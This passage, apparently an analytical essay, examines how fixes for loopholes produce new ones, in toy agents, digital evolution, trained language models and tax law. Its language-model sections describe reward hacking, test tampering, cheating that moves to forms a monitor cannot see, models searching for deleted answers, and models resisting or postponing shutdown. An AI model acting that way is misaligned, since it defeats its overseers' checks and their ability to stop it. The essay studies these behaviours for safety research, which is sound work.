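- **C1:** The agent always has a best action that leaves its reward function intact.
- **C2:** Each reward function gives the same scores whichever reward function the agent holds.
- **C3:** The rest of the world behaves the same way whichever reward function the agent holds.

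C1 fails if the Cat offers a large enough bribe or, in another of Holtman's examples, if an unstoppable weasel chews through the agent's wiring. The fixes for reward tampering also needed an assumption like C3, namely that the reward function is private.

Holtman discovered why C3 matters after failing to complete the proof without it. Suppose the agent builds a device that sabotages electric-car production whenever it detects an agent holding only the new rewards. The real agent never sets off the device, because its reward function contains both sets of rewards. But to calculate f_c, the agent imagines a world in which it holds only the new rewards, and the sabotage happens in that world. This lowers the second term of f_c, which raises the reward the agent receives at the press. In the simulations, the agent builds the device, then lobbies for an earlier press to collect that reward sooner.

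One remedy would be to surround the agent's computer with shielding and noise generators so that no device could detect which function the agent holds. Holtman preferred to change the calculation so that the imagined agent holds the same function as the real one. This leaves no difference for a device to detect, and the proof then needs only a version of C1.

Holtman concludes that the agent has all five properties that Soares and colleagues asked for, plus a sixth, which is that it maintains the equipment it will need after its stop button is pressed. The proof covers only two of these properties, that the agent obeys after a press and that it behaves normally before one. The agent maintains its equipment because of g_c, provided the world is not too hostile. The claim about stoppable subagents depends on Holtman's expectation that advanced agents will prefer subagents that can be stopped.

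The agent also leaves the button alone only if interfering with it would reduce production. In one simulation, pressing or disabling the button slightly changes how many cars the factory makes in that step. The agent doesn't interfere if doing so reduces production by 1%, but if it increases production by 1%, the agent either presses or disables the button, with no preference between the two. Holtman therefore recommends designing the button so that disabling it takes substantial resources. For example, the agent could keep its old rewards only while a control centre keeps sending it signed messages, so that it would have to steal or crack a secret key to fake them.

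In his second 2020 paper, Holtman found that an agent with all six properties may still lobby. In this version of the factory, people update the agent's rewards through a terminal. If the agent ignored the update and kept building petrol cars, people would attack the factory after about three steps and disable its petrol equipment, though lobbying could delay the attack. The real agent never ignores the update, so the attack never happens. But f_c is based on what the agent would have earned by ignoring the update, in which case it would have had to fend off the attack or lose its equipment. The payment is therefore too low to make up for the update, so the agent has a reason to delay the update.

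It does so when one act of lobbying is worth between 0.4 and 0.8 of a step. At 0.3 or less, lobbying achieves too little. At 1 or more, the imagined agent can hold off the attack so easily that f_c hardly falls. Holtman finds it encouraging that the problem disappears as the agent becomes more powerful, but this pattern comes from one small world. Holtman also doubts that designers can always remove the incentive completely.

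### Penalties for side effects

Holtman's patches concern a single button. Other researchers have tried to patch a much broader fault, which is that an agent may damage anything its reward function fails to mention. Their patch subtracts a penalty for changing the world:

total reward = task reward − β × deviation from a baseline.

The baseline is the state of the world used for comparison, and β sets the size of the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tested several versions of the penalty on programs that learned by trial and error in small gridworlds, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*.

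Deviation can be measured by how hard it would be for the agent to return to the baseline, but this measure misses any damage done after return becomes impossible. An agent that has broken one vase incurs no extra penalty for breaking another 99. In one of the gridworlds, a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The agent can take the shortest route by pushing the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good, or a slightly longer route by pushing it aside. Neither route lets the agent return to its exact starting position, so both incur the same penalty and the agent takes the shorter one.

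Krakovna and colleagues proposed "relative reachability" instead. This measures how much harder each possible state of the world is to reach now than it would be from the baseline, and averages the losses. A box in a corner makes more states unreachable than a box in the open, so the agent pushes the box aside rather than into the corner.

Choosing the baseline was harder. The table shows the results for a version of relative reachability that also counts delays in reaching a state.

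| Baseline | Leaves the sushi alone? | Keeps the vase safe? | Keeps the box out of the corner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting state | No | Yes | Yes |
| The world if the agent had done nothing since the start | Yes | No | Yes |
| The world if the agent had done nothing in the last step | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the sushi test, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person. Once the person eats it, the world can't return to its starting state. An agent with the starting-state baseline takes the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty, though without the penalty it would have no reason to touch the food.

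The second baseline solves this, because the person would also have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing. But in the vase test, the agent earns a reward of 50 for rescuing a vase about to fall off a belt. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent takes the vase off the belt, collects the reward, and puts the vase back on the belt to fall and break. Researchers call this "offsetting". It is another second-order loophole, because without the penalty the agent would gain nothing by returning the vase.

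The third baseline compares the world with what it would have been if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized once for moving the vase and gains nothing by undoing the move later. This version passed all three tests. However, Krakovna and colleagues made passing more likely by trying eight values of β for each penalty and keeping the one that worked best according to the designers' true preferences, which a real designer may have no way to measure.

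They also tested whether penalties would stop an agent from disabling an off switch that could end its task early. With the do-nothing baseline, penalizing only lost options did not stop the agent. Penalizing any change, including gained options, did stop it, but would also discourage improvements.

### Delayed damage and the return of offsetting

The last-step baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, so there is no penalty yet. When the vase hits the ground, there is still no penalty, because it would have broken whatever the agent did in the last step. Designers can patch this by simulating the future from both the current state and the baseline state, with the agent doing nothing further, and comparing the results.

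*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a case that this patch misses. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The simulated future contains a broken vase, so the agent receives the penalty as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, the broken vase is part of the baseline, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door.

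Krakovna and colleagues now recommended comparing the world with one where the agent had done nothing since the start. They also replaced the penalty with a bonus for keeping possible future tasks achievable. Without a baseline, the bonus made the agent take the sushi, since a future task might need it. To prevent this, they counted only tasks that would still have been achievable if the agent had done nothing. They proved that, in a world without chance, this bonus gives the agent no reason to interfere with events it did not cause.

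The exact method avoided interference and side effects in every gridworld where it could run, but it ran out of memory on the largest puzzle. An agent that used a neural network to estimate the bonus could handle that puzzle and caused about one side effect per attempt, compared with three for an agent without the bonus.

Going back to the do-nothing baseline also brought back offsetting. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses Krakovna and colleagues' proposal to fix this by rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays complete. The agent would then lose reward by putting the vase back on the belt. But an agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes its work has a new reason to prevent its own shutdown. The reward might also outweigh any harm that the completed task causes later, and some tasks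 have no end point.

Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting is still unsolved, because designers need to prevent some kinds and encourage others. Closing the door is offsetting too, since it undoes something the agent did earlier. They suggest using a causal graph to identify the consequences of completing the task, such as the intact vase, and preventing the agent from reversing those but no others. This requires a correct graph and, so far, a task with a clear goal.

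They also point out that doing nothing is not always a safe standard, since an agent driving on a motorway would crash if it did nothing. A penalty based on the size of a change also doesn't account for whether the change is bad. In one of their examples, an agent runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. No value of β fixes this, because a high one shuts the plant down and a low one leaves the toxic reaction as the best choice.

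### Handing the work to a subagent

Some penalties are meant to keep an agent from gaining power by measuring changes in its "attainable utility", which is how well it could pursue each of several other goals if it tried. Armstrong found that an agent can get around these penalties by building a subagent, because they measure only what the agent itself could achieve.

In Armstrong's example, a robot gets its reward when any robot reaches a blue button, and its penalty depends on how quickly it could reach a red button. It can build a second robot from nearby parts and program it to neither help nor hinder the first robot if that robot heads for the red button, and otherwise to pursue the first robot's goal. Building the second robot incurs no penalty because the first could still reach the red button just as quickly. The first robot then does nothing, which never incurs a penalty under the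 last-step baseline, so the second robot is free to act.

The do-nothing baseline restricts the pair more, but still leaves a loophole. In another layout, the first robot starts eight squares from the red button and is penalized if it gets any closer, so it has to take a 28-turn detour to the blue button to avoid the penalty. A subagent can take the direct route in nine turns, because its distance from the red button doesn't count. The first robot therefore gains if it can build the subagent in fewer than 19 turns without a penalty. This is a second-order loophole, because the robot would have no reason to build a subagent if it could take the direct route itself without a penalty.

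One proposed repair was to add a goal that creating any subagent would disturb. Armstrong, in comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, replied that this requires a general way to identify subagents, which he suspects is impossible. Even if subagents could be identified, the penalty for building one would have to exceed the penalties the agent avoids by having it. Holtman's engine line had the same definition problem. Armstrong worked out these tricks by hand, so they prove that the loophole exists but not that a program trained in such a world would find it.

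### A wargame and a digital ecosystem

Eurisko, an older program, designed naval fleets that exploited loopholes in revised rules. The original rules required each fleet to hold back a minimum share of its tonnage as fuel ships, and Eurisko suggested using warships as the fuel ships. The rules explicitly allowed other ships to trade places with those held back, but human players had done this only in desperation, near the end of a battle that was almost a stalemate.

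Lenat's report of new loopholes in the revised rules is first-hand, but he also created the program. The rules changed in more than one way, so we cannot tell from the report which change led to the ships that sank themselves. The report shows that a patch can backfire in a real contest, but it does not show how often this happens.

In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of first-hand anecdotes from researchers, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) describe a clearer sequence of patches. The biologist and computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with occasional mutations, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

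Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received them. Stopping helped them only because the patch had added this test. Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the main one. Certain tasks sped up copying, and the organisms evolved to perform them only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster in the main environment.

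Lehman and colleagues collected such stories because they were surprising, so the collection doesn't show how many patches work without trouble. But Ofria's organisms, unlike Holtman's all-knowing agent, had no foresight, and they still evolved two ways past the test through mutation and selection. Ofria finally succeeded by dropping the separate test and tracking copying speeds along each line of descent in the main environment. The system deleted any organism that was about to copy itself faster than its ancestors had.

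## Experiments on trained language models

Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, through a process that resembles the selection of Ofria's organisms. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes whatever scored well more likely. A model can therefore learn to cheat without working out that cheating raises its score. It may also work this out, because it can read its instructions, the files around it and sometimes the grader itself. Researchers have tried to correct such cheating, known as reward hacking, with further training, penalties, reworded tasks, repaired graders and direct instructions.

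### Training the habit away

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models that learn simple forms of gaming go on to tamper with their own reward. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), some did, but in fewer than 1% of cases. Neither retraining the models to stop the early gaming nor training them to be harmless eliminated the tampering. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence on reward hacking as only "weakly plausible", partly because the rates are low and nobody has confirmed that the behaviour emerges under natural conditions.

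The result is better described as an incomplete correction than as displacement. The remaining tampering is not a second-order loophole, because it would have earned reward without the retraining too. It would count as displacement only if it became more common once the early gaming stopped.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks they could cheat on. Models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. They sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious actors and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct "emergent misalignment".

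The team then gave the models ordinary safety training, which uses human judgments of conversations. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the misconduct disappeared from tests that looked like conversations, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model carried out tasks with tools.

Dubiński and colleagues found a similar pattern. They trained GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws, then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The model gave almost no harmful answers to standard test questions. When the prompt asked for answers in the form of Python code, the rate was about ten times higher, but still only 0.41%. The effect was much larger when they mixed the two kinds of data in training. With 20% flawed code and 80% ordinary conversation, the model gave harmful answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the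 time, but the coding prompt raised this to 22.3%.

These corrections were too narrow, like the ban on breaking white vases. They taught the models to behave well in situations that resembled the corrective training, but left much of the old behaviour in place elsewhere. They can mislead developers who run only the standard tests, although they did not create a new incentive.

### Permitting the hack during training

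Another approach, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model, during training only, that the unwanted behaviour is allowed or even requested. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried this in four settings in *Inoculation Prompting*. For example, to stop a model from learning to write code that works only on the test cases, they trained it with prompts that asked for such code. The models learned less of the unwanted behaviour, without losing much of the ability the training was meant to teach.

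The method leaves the reward unchanged but changes the meaning of the behaviour that earns it, because a model that cheats with permission is following instructions. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%, although the models still cheated. They suggest that models learn from their original training text to associate cheating with bad conduct in general, and that permission breaks this association.

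In some experiments, the cheating itself also nearly stopped once researchers removed the permission to cheat. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes an arithmetic game in which two Qwen models were told in the prompt that they could rewrite the test to accept any answer. Both cheated almost every time during training, but almost never after the researchers removed that statement.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) repeated the main result with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. It used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. The models that learned to cheat did so nearly every time by the end of training, and their five training runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure of misconduct. Models trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. Training on a version of the tasks without the loopholes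 also prevented the rise in misconduct, so fixing the environment worked in this case.

Jose and Stastny then tried to build the permission into the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The model endorsed this view when questioned, even under pressure to abandon it. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the association they were meant to break. The patch backfired, but the wider misconduct earned the model no reward, so it was not a second-order loophole.

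In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute report a less favourable result. They trained four open models, which consistently learned to cheat when told about the loopholes but did not consistently develop wider misconduct. Inoculation prompting showed no clear benefit in the one model they tried it on, and on two tests, misconduct was most frequent with inoculation prompts. This is weak evidence against the method, because there was only one training run for each prompt wording. The researchers also limited how far training could change the model, and later found that removing this limit can produce more misconduct.

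The permission can also become a trigger, which is a stronger reason for caution. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on ordinary examples mixed with 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography. When a test question used the same format as those 90 answers, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. They then added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" throughout training. Seven of ten models trained this way gave the name in at most 1% of responses without the instruction, but the rate was close to 100% with it. Some models also responded to the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

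The model gains nothing by responding to the trigger, so this is not a second-order loophole either. But the patch seems to have made the unwanted behaviour easier to provoke in some contexts, and the developers would have to guess which ones.

The problem may be smaller in the kind of training that MacDiarmid and colleagues used, where a model learns from its own attempts and reasons before it answers. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, then tested on other questions with the inoculation prompt repeated. It gave harmful responses 11.6% of the time when it had learned from its own answers and 21.6% when it had learned from another model's. In a separate comparison, training DeepSeek-V3.1 on reasoning as well as answers lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%.

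### Penalising the hacks a monitor can see

The clearest measurement of displacement comes from Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They trained Qwen3-8B on the same arithmetic game, in which a model must combine a list of numbers to reach a target, using each number once. The model returns its solution together with the code that tests it, and earns full reward if the solution passes. It can cheat by:

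- replacing the test with one that always passes;
- removing the rule that each number can be used only once;
- swapping the problem for an easier one.

The researchers used a monitor that detected only the first kind of cheating, replacing the test. Without correction, the model learned to do this in most attempts. When they penalised each case the monitor caught, the model stopped replacing the test, but in about 26% of attempts it removed the rule about using each number once. The monitor could not detect this, so a developer who relied on it would have seen no cheating. The result was similar whatever the size of the penalty.

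Removing the rule would have earned full reward even before the penalty, so this is displacement. The same thing happened with a tiny model trained on a simpler task, answering questions such as what colour a banana is. A flaw in the grader gave a small bonus for words such as "actually" and "indeed", and the monitor could detect "actually" but not "indeed". After training with a penalty, the model consistently wrote "indeed".

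A monitor can also create a loophole of its own. Ward and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained against an AI judge learned to trick it by impersonating the judge. This earns a model reward only if the judge's verdict affects that reward. Penalizing a model's visible reasoning carries a similar risk, because it can teach the model to hide its intentions instead of giving them up.

Ward and colleagues' own method leaves the monitor's judgments out of the reward. They add two extra sets of parameters, the numbers that store what a model learns, to the model. When the monitor flags an attempt, training changes only one of these sets, which the developers delete after training. Training updates the other set on the remaining attempts and on separate programming tasks that offer no way to cheat.

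Before the deletion, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards, cheating of every kind fell to nearly zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems honestly than it had at the start. Deleting the extra parameters without using the monitor to sort the attempts left cheating at about 22%, so the sorting seems to help reduce cheating.

This resembles Sanchirico's distinction between punishing concealment and making it less productive. The monitor's verdict doesn't affect the model's reward, so the model gains nothing by evading it. The incentive to cheat remains during training, but the developers remove most of what the model learned from it. The results cover fairly small models and simple tasks, and the method needs some training tasks without loopholes.

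### Repairing the tasks and the graders

Developers can also remove the opportunity to cheat. Many training tasks give the model a real software project with a bug and use hidden tests to check its fix. If developers prepare a task carelessly, they can leave the real fix in the project's files, where the model can copy it.

Reports from two developers describe such leaks. The models in *Maco-RL* (2026) retrieved repairs from the record of past changes and copied working code from leftover files. The developers deleted these sources and isolated the tests so that models could not alter them. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the developers had an AI agent attack the training tasks. It found many ways to cheat that they had not seen during training and that their usual cleaning had missed. They repeated the process until the agent could no longer cheat on any task.

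In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how well such repairs hold up against stronger models. They first moved grading into a separate environment that the agent cannot edit. One copy of a fairly weak model, GPT-5.6-Luna, then looked for ways to cheat while another repaired the grader. Each repaired grader had to accept known honest solutions, and a fresh model had to be able to solve the task. The table shows results for three stronger models on 102 computing tasks, as percentages of attempts.

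| Model | Successful cheating, before and after | Successful cheating with sight of the grader's code, before and after | Tasks solved when not asked to cheat, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5%, 7.8% | 82.4%, 49.3% | 90.5%, 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9%, 12.1% | 99.3%, 63.1% | 93.1%, 91.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2%, 8.2% | 83.3%, 40.2% | 80.7%, 79.1% |

These models were trying to cheat, so the figures measure how easily a model can cheat, not how often it would do so unprompted. The repairs largely stopped attackers who could not see the grader, and barely affected ordinary performance. An attacker who could read the grader's code still succeeded about half the time.

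Repeated repair worked better than a single round. In one task, the separate grading environment still received the agent's whole working folder, so the agent could replace the real tests with its own. The next repair let through only the file the agent was supposed to change. When Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks and made only one repair, Opus 5 still cheated successfully in 83.3% of attempts when it could see the code. Skipping the checks on honest solutions lowered this to 72.5%, but the share of tasks solved when the model wasn't asked to cheat also fell, to 83.0%.

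An earlier study found a smaller improvement. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) reports that repairs made with Gemini 3 Flash cut a stronger model's success at cheating from 39.2% to 16.7%. It also points out that this kind of process can repair only the exploits its attacker discovers.

The number of loopholes found depends heavily on the attacker. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) used AI models to look for incorrect repairs that would pass the tests in 49 software tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 found them for 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 57.8%. So when the attacking agent for MiMo-V2.6 ran out of exploits, a better one might still have found more. Rajan also examined a later set of tasks, after its maintainers had repaired or retired 480 out of 731. In a sample of 100 tasks from this set,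 23 still accepted an incorrect solution.

Repairs can also reject correct work. Rajan had a model write new tests to block the exploits, and 61.9% of these tests rejected the correct solution. A model trained on such a test would earn nothing for the right answer, and could have a reason to write code that satisfies the faulty test instead. That would be a second-order loophole, because the repair itself created the reward for satisfying the faulty test. Rajan did not train a model to see whether this happens.

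The remedy was to run each new test on both the correct and the incorrect solution. An AI judge reported that seven tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. With this check, Rajan produced working tests for 290 of the 324 incorrect solutions found in one model's training data.

A model may keep looking for a loophole after it has been closed. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave recent coding models 20 difficult tasks from three large software projects, after deleting the answers from the projects' histories and cutting off the internet. Nearly every model still tried to find the deleted answers on at least some tasks, mostly the hardest ones. The models usually started with an honest attempt. When that stalled, they looked through the project's history, then the raw storage underneath it, and then the rest of the computer.

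The models moved from one blocked route to the next, as the argument about displacement predicts, although none of the routes worked. Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut during earlier training on tasks that leaked their answers. That is plausible, but the experiment did not compare models trained with and without such leaks. A model could also have a reason to look if it was merely unsure whether the answer was there.

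### Telling the model not to

The simplest patch is to tell the model not to use a specific trick. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested this in eight settings, including one where a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. The instruction reduced cheating in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already had a low rate. It nearly eliminated the invalid sales but made much less difference in the coding tasks.

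Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tried letting models decline impossible tasks. In one task, a file that should have contained instructions was empty. When told they could skip a task they couldn't solve, most models invented an answer less than 3% of the time, and Grok 4 did so 7% of the time. The same approach worked less well for coding. The researchers expect instructions to be less effective in ordinary use, because developers will not know every trick in advance.

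In a similar test of shutdown, which Thorstad describes, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems, using a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, the models learned that using the command again would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown and carried on in 88 to 95% of runs.

The researchers then added an instruction to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% when they explained that the instruction applied even if it interrupted the task, and to 2% when they said that the instruction "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

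In 2025, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, found that the models might not have understood what they were supposed to do. When the researchers told three leading models that complying meant continuing to use the command that fetched the next problem, none resisted. The resistance also disappeared when the researchers told the models that they were being shut down so they could be deleted and replaced by something more capable.

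This suggests that much of the resistance came from conflicting instructions. A model told to finish a task and given a vague warning about shutdown may treat the shutdown as an obstacle. Thorstad adds that the study covered one harmless task, and that most of the remaining trouble came from one model. The evidence is too limited to show that clear instructions would work when a model had more at stake. The study also didn't test whether rewarding shutdown would lead a model to seek it, since the patch was an instruction.

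A newer and much larger evaluation had less clear-cut results. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of agents at work and asked seven models to continue from there. The 63,000 tests covered two sets of programming tasks and a set of sessions from real developers. In the main version, the model could check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine. Models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks.

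The researchers also ran the programming tasks without the signature system. In a final test, also without it, they hid fake shutdown requests in files and data the models would read, so stopping was the wrong response. The table gives the results for the harder set of programming tasks.

| Model | Ignored or refused genuine requests, with signatures | Ignored or refused genuine requests, without signatures | Stopped for fake requests |
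|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

Without signatures, the models that obeyed genuine requests most readily were generally also the easiest to stop with a fake one. This suggests that an agent that obeys any text telling it to stop opens a new loophole for outsiders, who have a reason to forge such text if they want to disrupt its work. Signatures are an obvious remedy, but Biyani and colleagues did not test fake requests with signatures available. The version with signatures also named a trusted operator and reminded the model that it could check each request, so the signatures may not explain all of the improvement.

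In the developers' sessions, 60.8% of the failures to comply with a shutdown request came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi K3 verified one request and then postponed the shutdown because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". When told in another request that its computing budget was nearly used up, it hurried to finish.

### How closely the models resemble maximisers

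The agents in the proofs accept any gain in expected utility, however small. Training pushes models in this direction. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four models before and after reinforcement learning that taught them to reason, and found that it increased cheating by 32% to 170%. The increase was much larger in coding tasks than elsewhere, possibly because much of the training involved code. Giving a model more time to reason also tended to increase cheating slightly, though every model cheated less in at least one setting.

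The training process often looks more like a reward maximiser than the model does. In Ward and colleagues' experiment, training steered Qwen3-8B towards whatever still earned reward, without the model needing to plan this. Inoculation prompting is harder to reconcile with a model that cares only about reward, because giving the model permission to cheat changes how it behaves afterwards, even though the cheating earns the same reward either way.

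The shutdown results don't fit the proofs closely either. An agent that expected to lose by being shut down should still have a reason to resist after someone explains the command, or after it learns that it will be deleted. Kimi K3's stated reason, that it wanted to submit its work, is closer to what the proofs describe, but it may not be what caused the behaviour.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in gridworlds. Without any training on these tasks, leading models often earned high visible reward while failing on a hidden measure of safety. In some cases where they appeared to act safely, they had misunderstood the task, so their behaviour was not evidence of good aims. A more capable model might understand the task and take the unsafe route.

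## Case histories and natural experiments in tax law

People who rearrange their affairs to cut a tax bill usually understand the rules well, whereas a language model may get round a rule because it has misunderstood its instructions. Tax records show how these people respond when the rules change.

### The window tax

From 1696 to 1851, English households paid a tax based on the number of windows in their home. Parliament meant it as a tax on wealth. Collectors could count windows from the street, whereas an earlier tax on hearths had required them to come inside. But many people bricked up windows to reduce their tax. *The Window Tax* (Oates and Schwab, 2015) measured this response using local tax records.

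Between 1747 and 1757, homes with fewer than ten windows were exempt from the window tax. The rate was 6 pence per window for homes with 10 to 14 windows, 9 pence for 15 to 19, and 12 pence for 20 or more. Each rate applied to every window in the home, so the tenth window added 60 pence to the bill, not 6. Economists call such a jump a notch. A household that valued its tenth window at less than 60 pence a year was better off without it.

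The table shows how many windows people had near each notch, in a sample of 496 homes, mostly from the market town of Ludlow.

| Most windows before the notch | Extra tax for one more window | Homes with one fewer | Homes with exactly this number | Homes with one more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 60 pence | 4.2% | 18.8% | 4.2% |
| 14 | 51 pence | 6.0% | 17.7% | 1.6% |
| 19 | 69 pence | 3.4% | 6.5% | 1.0% |

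Apart from the tax, it is hard to see why homes with nine windows would be more than four times as common as homes with eight or ten. In 1761, Parliament extended the tax to homes with eight or nine windows, so seven became the most windows a home could have without paying it. Among 170 homes from the next few years, 27.4% had exactly seven windows, compared with 3.0% in the earlier sample. The two samples come from different parts of England, which may explain some of the difference. But Oates and Schwab quote the historian Dorothy George, who reported that the number of seven-window homes in England and Wales fell by nearly two-thirds when Parliament began taxing them in 1766.

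A household that bricks up its tenth window loses light and air, and the government gains no revenue. Oates and Schwab estimated this kind of loss with a simulation of 1,000 households, which they adjusted to match the records. Households that stopped at a notch had a loss equal to 62% of the tax they paid, on top of the tax itself. For all households together, the extra loss was 13.4% of revenue. These figures are rough because Oates and Schwab found no direct evidence on the price of windows and assumed that a tax of 6 pence doubled it (Schwab and Oates 2014, the working-paper version).

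Parliament could have avoided the notch at nine by charging 6 pence only for each window beyond the ninth. A household that valued its tenth window at 24 pence would then have kept it, but one that valued it at 4 pence would still have bricked it up. A schedule without jumps removes the extra incentive to stop at nine, but still gives households a reason to have fewer windows. It also raises less money at the same rate, since a home with 14 windows would have paid 30 pence instead of 84.

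The 1747 law also included a patch that seems to have worked. Households had been boarding up windows until the collector left, so Parliament introduced a fine of 240 pence, 20 to 40 times the tax on a window, for each one they reopened without notice. Evasion apparently fell significantly, but Parliament improved the administration of the tax at the same time, so the fine may not explain the whole drop. Households could still avoid the tax legally by blocking windows permanently.

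### Companies that move abroad on paper

In a corporate inversion, a US company arranges for a foreign company to become its parent, often without moving its headquarters or staff. In the first known case, in 1983, the engineering company McDermott moved its tax residence to Panama but kept its headquarters in the US. Until 2018, a company with a US parent owed US tax on its worldwide profits, though it could usually postpone the tax on foreign profits until it brought them home. An inverted company could escape US tax on foreign profits. Its new parent could also lend money to the US business, which deducted the interest from its taxable profits.

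The Congressional Budget Office's *An Analysis of Corporate Inversions* (2017) estimates that profitable companies that inverted between 1994 and 2014 cut their worldwide tax from an average of 29% of earnings to 18%. By the early 2000s, many were inverting by setting up a new parent in Bermuda or the Cayman Islands, where they did little or no business.

Congress responded in 2004 with an ownership test, which is now in the Internal Revenue Code's *Rules relating to expatriated entities and their foreign parents*. The test depends on how much of the new parent belongs to the US company's former shareholders because of their old shares:

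- **80% or more:** the US taxes the new parent as an American company.
- **At least 60% but less than 80%:** the parent counts as foreign, but for ten years the company faces limits on using credits and losses to reduce US tax on assets it moves out.
- **Less than 60%:** neither penalty applies.

A company also escapes both penalties if it has substantial business activities in its new parent's country.

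The test ended simple moves to tax havens, but it left two other routes open. The Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Expatriation, Inversions, and Mergers* (2019) describes how Aon, Ensco and Rowan moved to Britain using the exception for business activities. In 2012, the Treasury nearly closed this route by raising the share of business activity a company needed in the new country from 10% to 25%. The cash-machine operator Cardtronics still planned to use it in 2016.

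The other route was to merge with a foreign company. If a US company was worth 100, merging with a partner worth slightly more than 25 left the US company's shareholders with less than 80% of the merged company. A partner worth about 67 left them with less than 60%.

Both routes are examples of displacement. A merger could have produced the same tax saving before 2004, but companies did not need a partner then because they could merge with their own subsidiaries.

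### Working on the ownership test

The test also created second-order loopholes, because companies could now gain by changing the ownership percentage. Suppose a US company worth 100 merges with a foreign company whose business is worth 12. The US shareholders would own 89% of the merged company. If the foreign company also holds 18 in bank deposits, their share drops to 77%. The US company could instead reduce its own value by paying its shareholders a large dividend before the merger. Without the test, neither the deposits nor the dividend would have affected the company's tax residence.

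In September 2014, the Treasury announced rules against both tricks, and the IRS's *Inversions and Related Transactions* (2016) put them into effect. If cash and similar assets make up more than half of the foreign side's property, the calculation leaves out the stock that represents them. It also ignores unusually large payouts by the US company in the three years before the merger. In the example, the shareholders' share would return to 89%.

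Ten companies had announced inversions earlier in 2014, but only four completed them. Three of the other six sold themselves to foreign companies instead, according to the Congressional Budget Office. This also made them foreign for tax purposes, so it was another case of displacement. These sales may have been worse for the US economy than inversions, because a company under foreign control is more likely to move its operations abroad.

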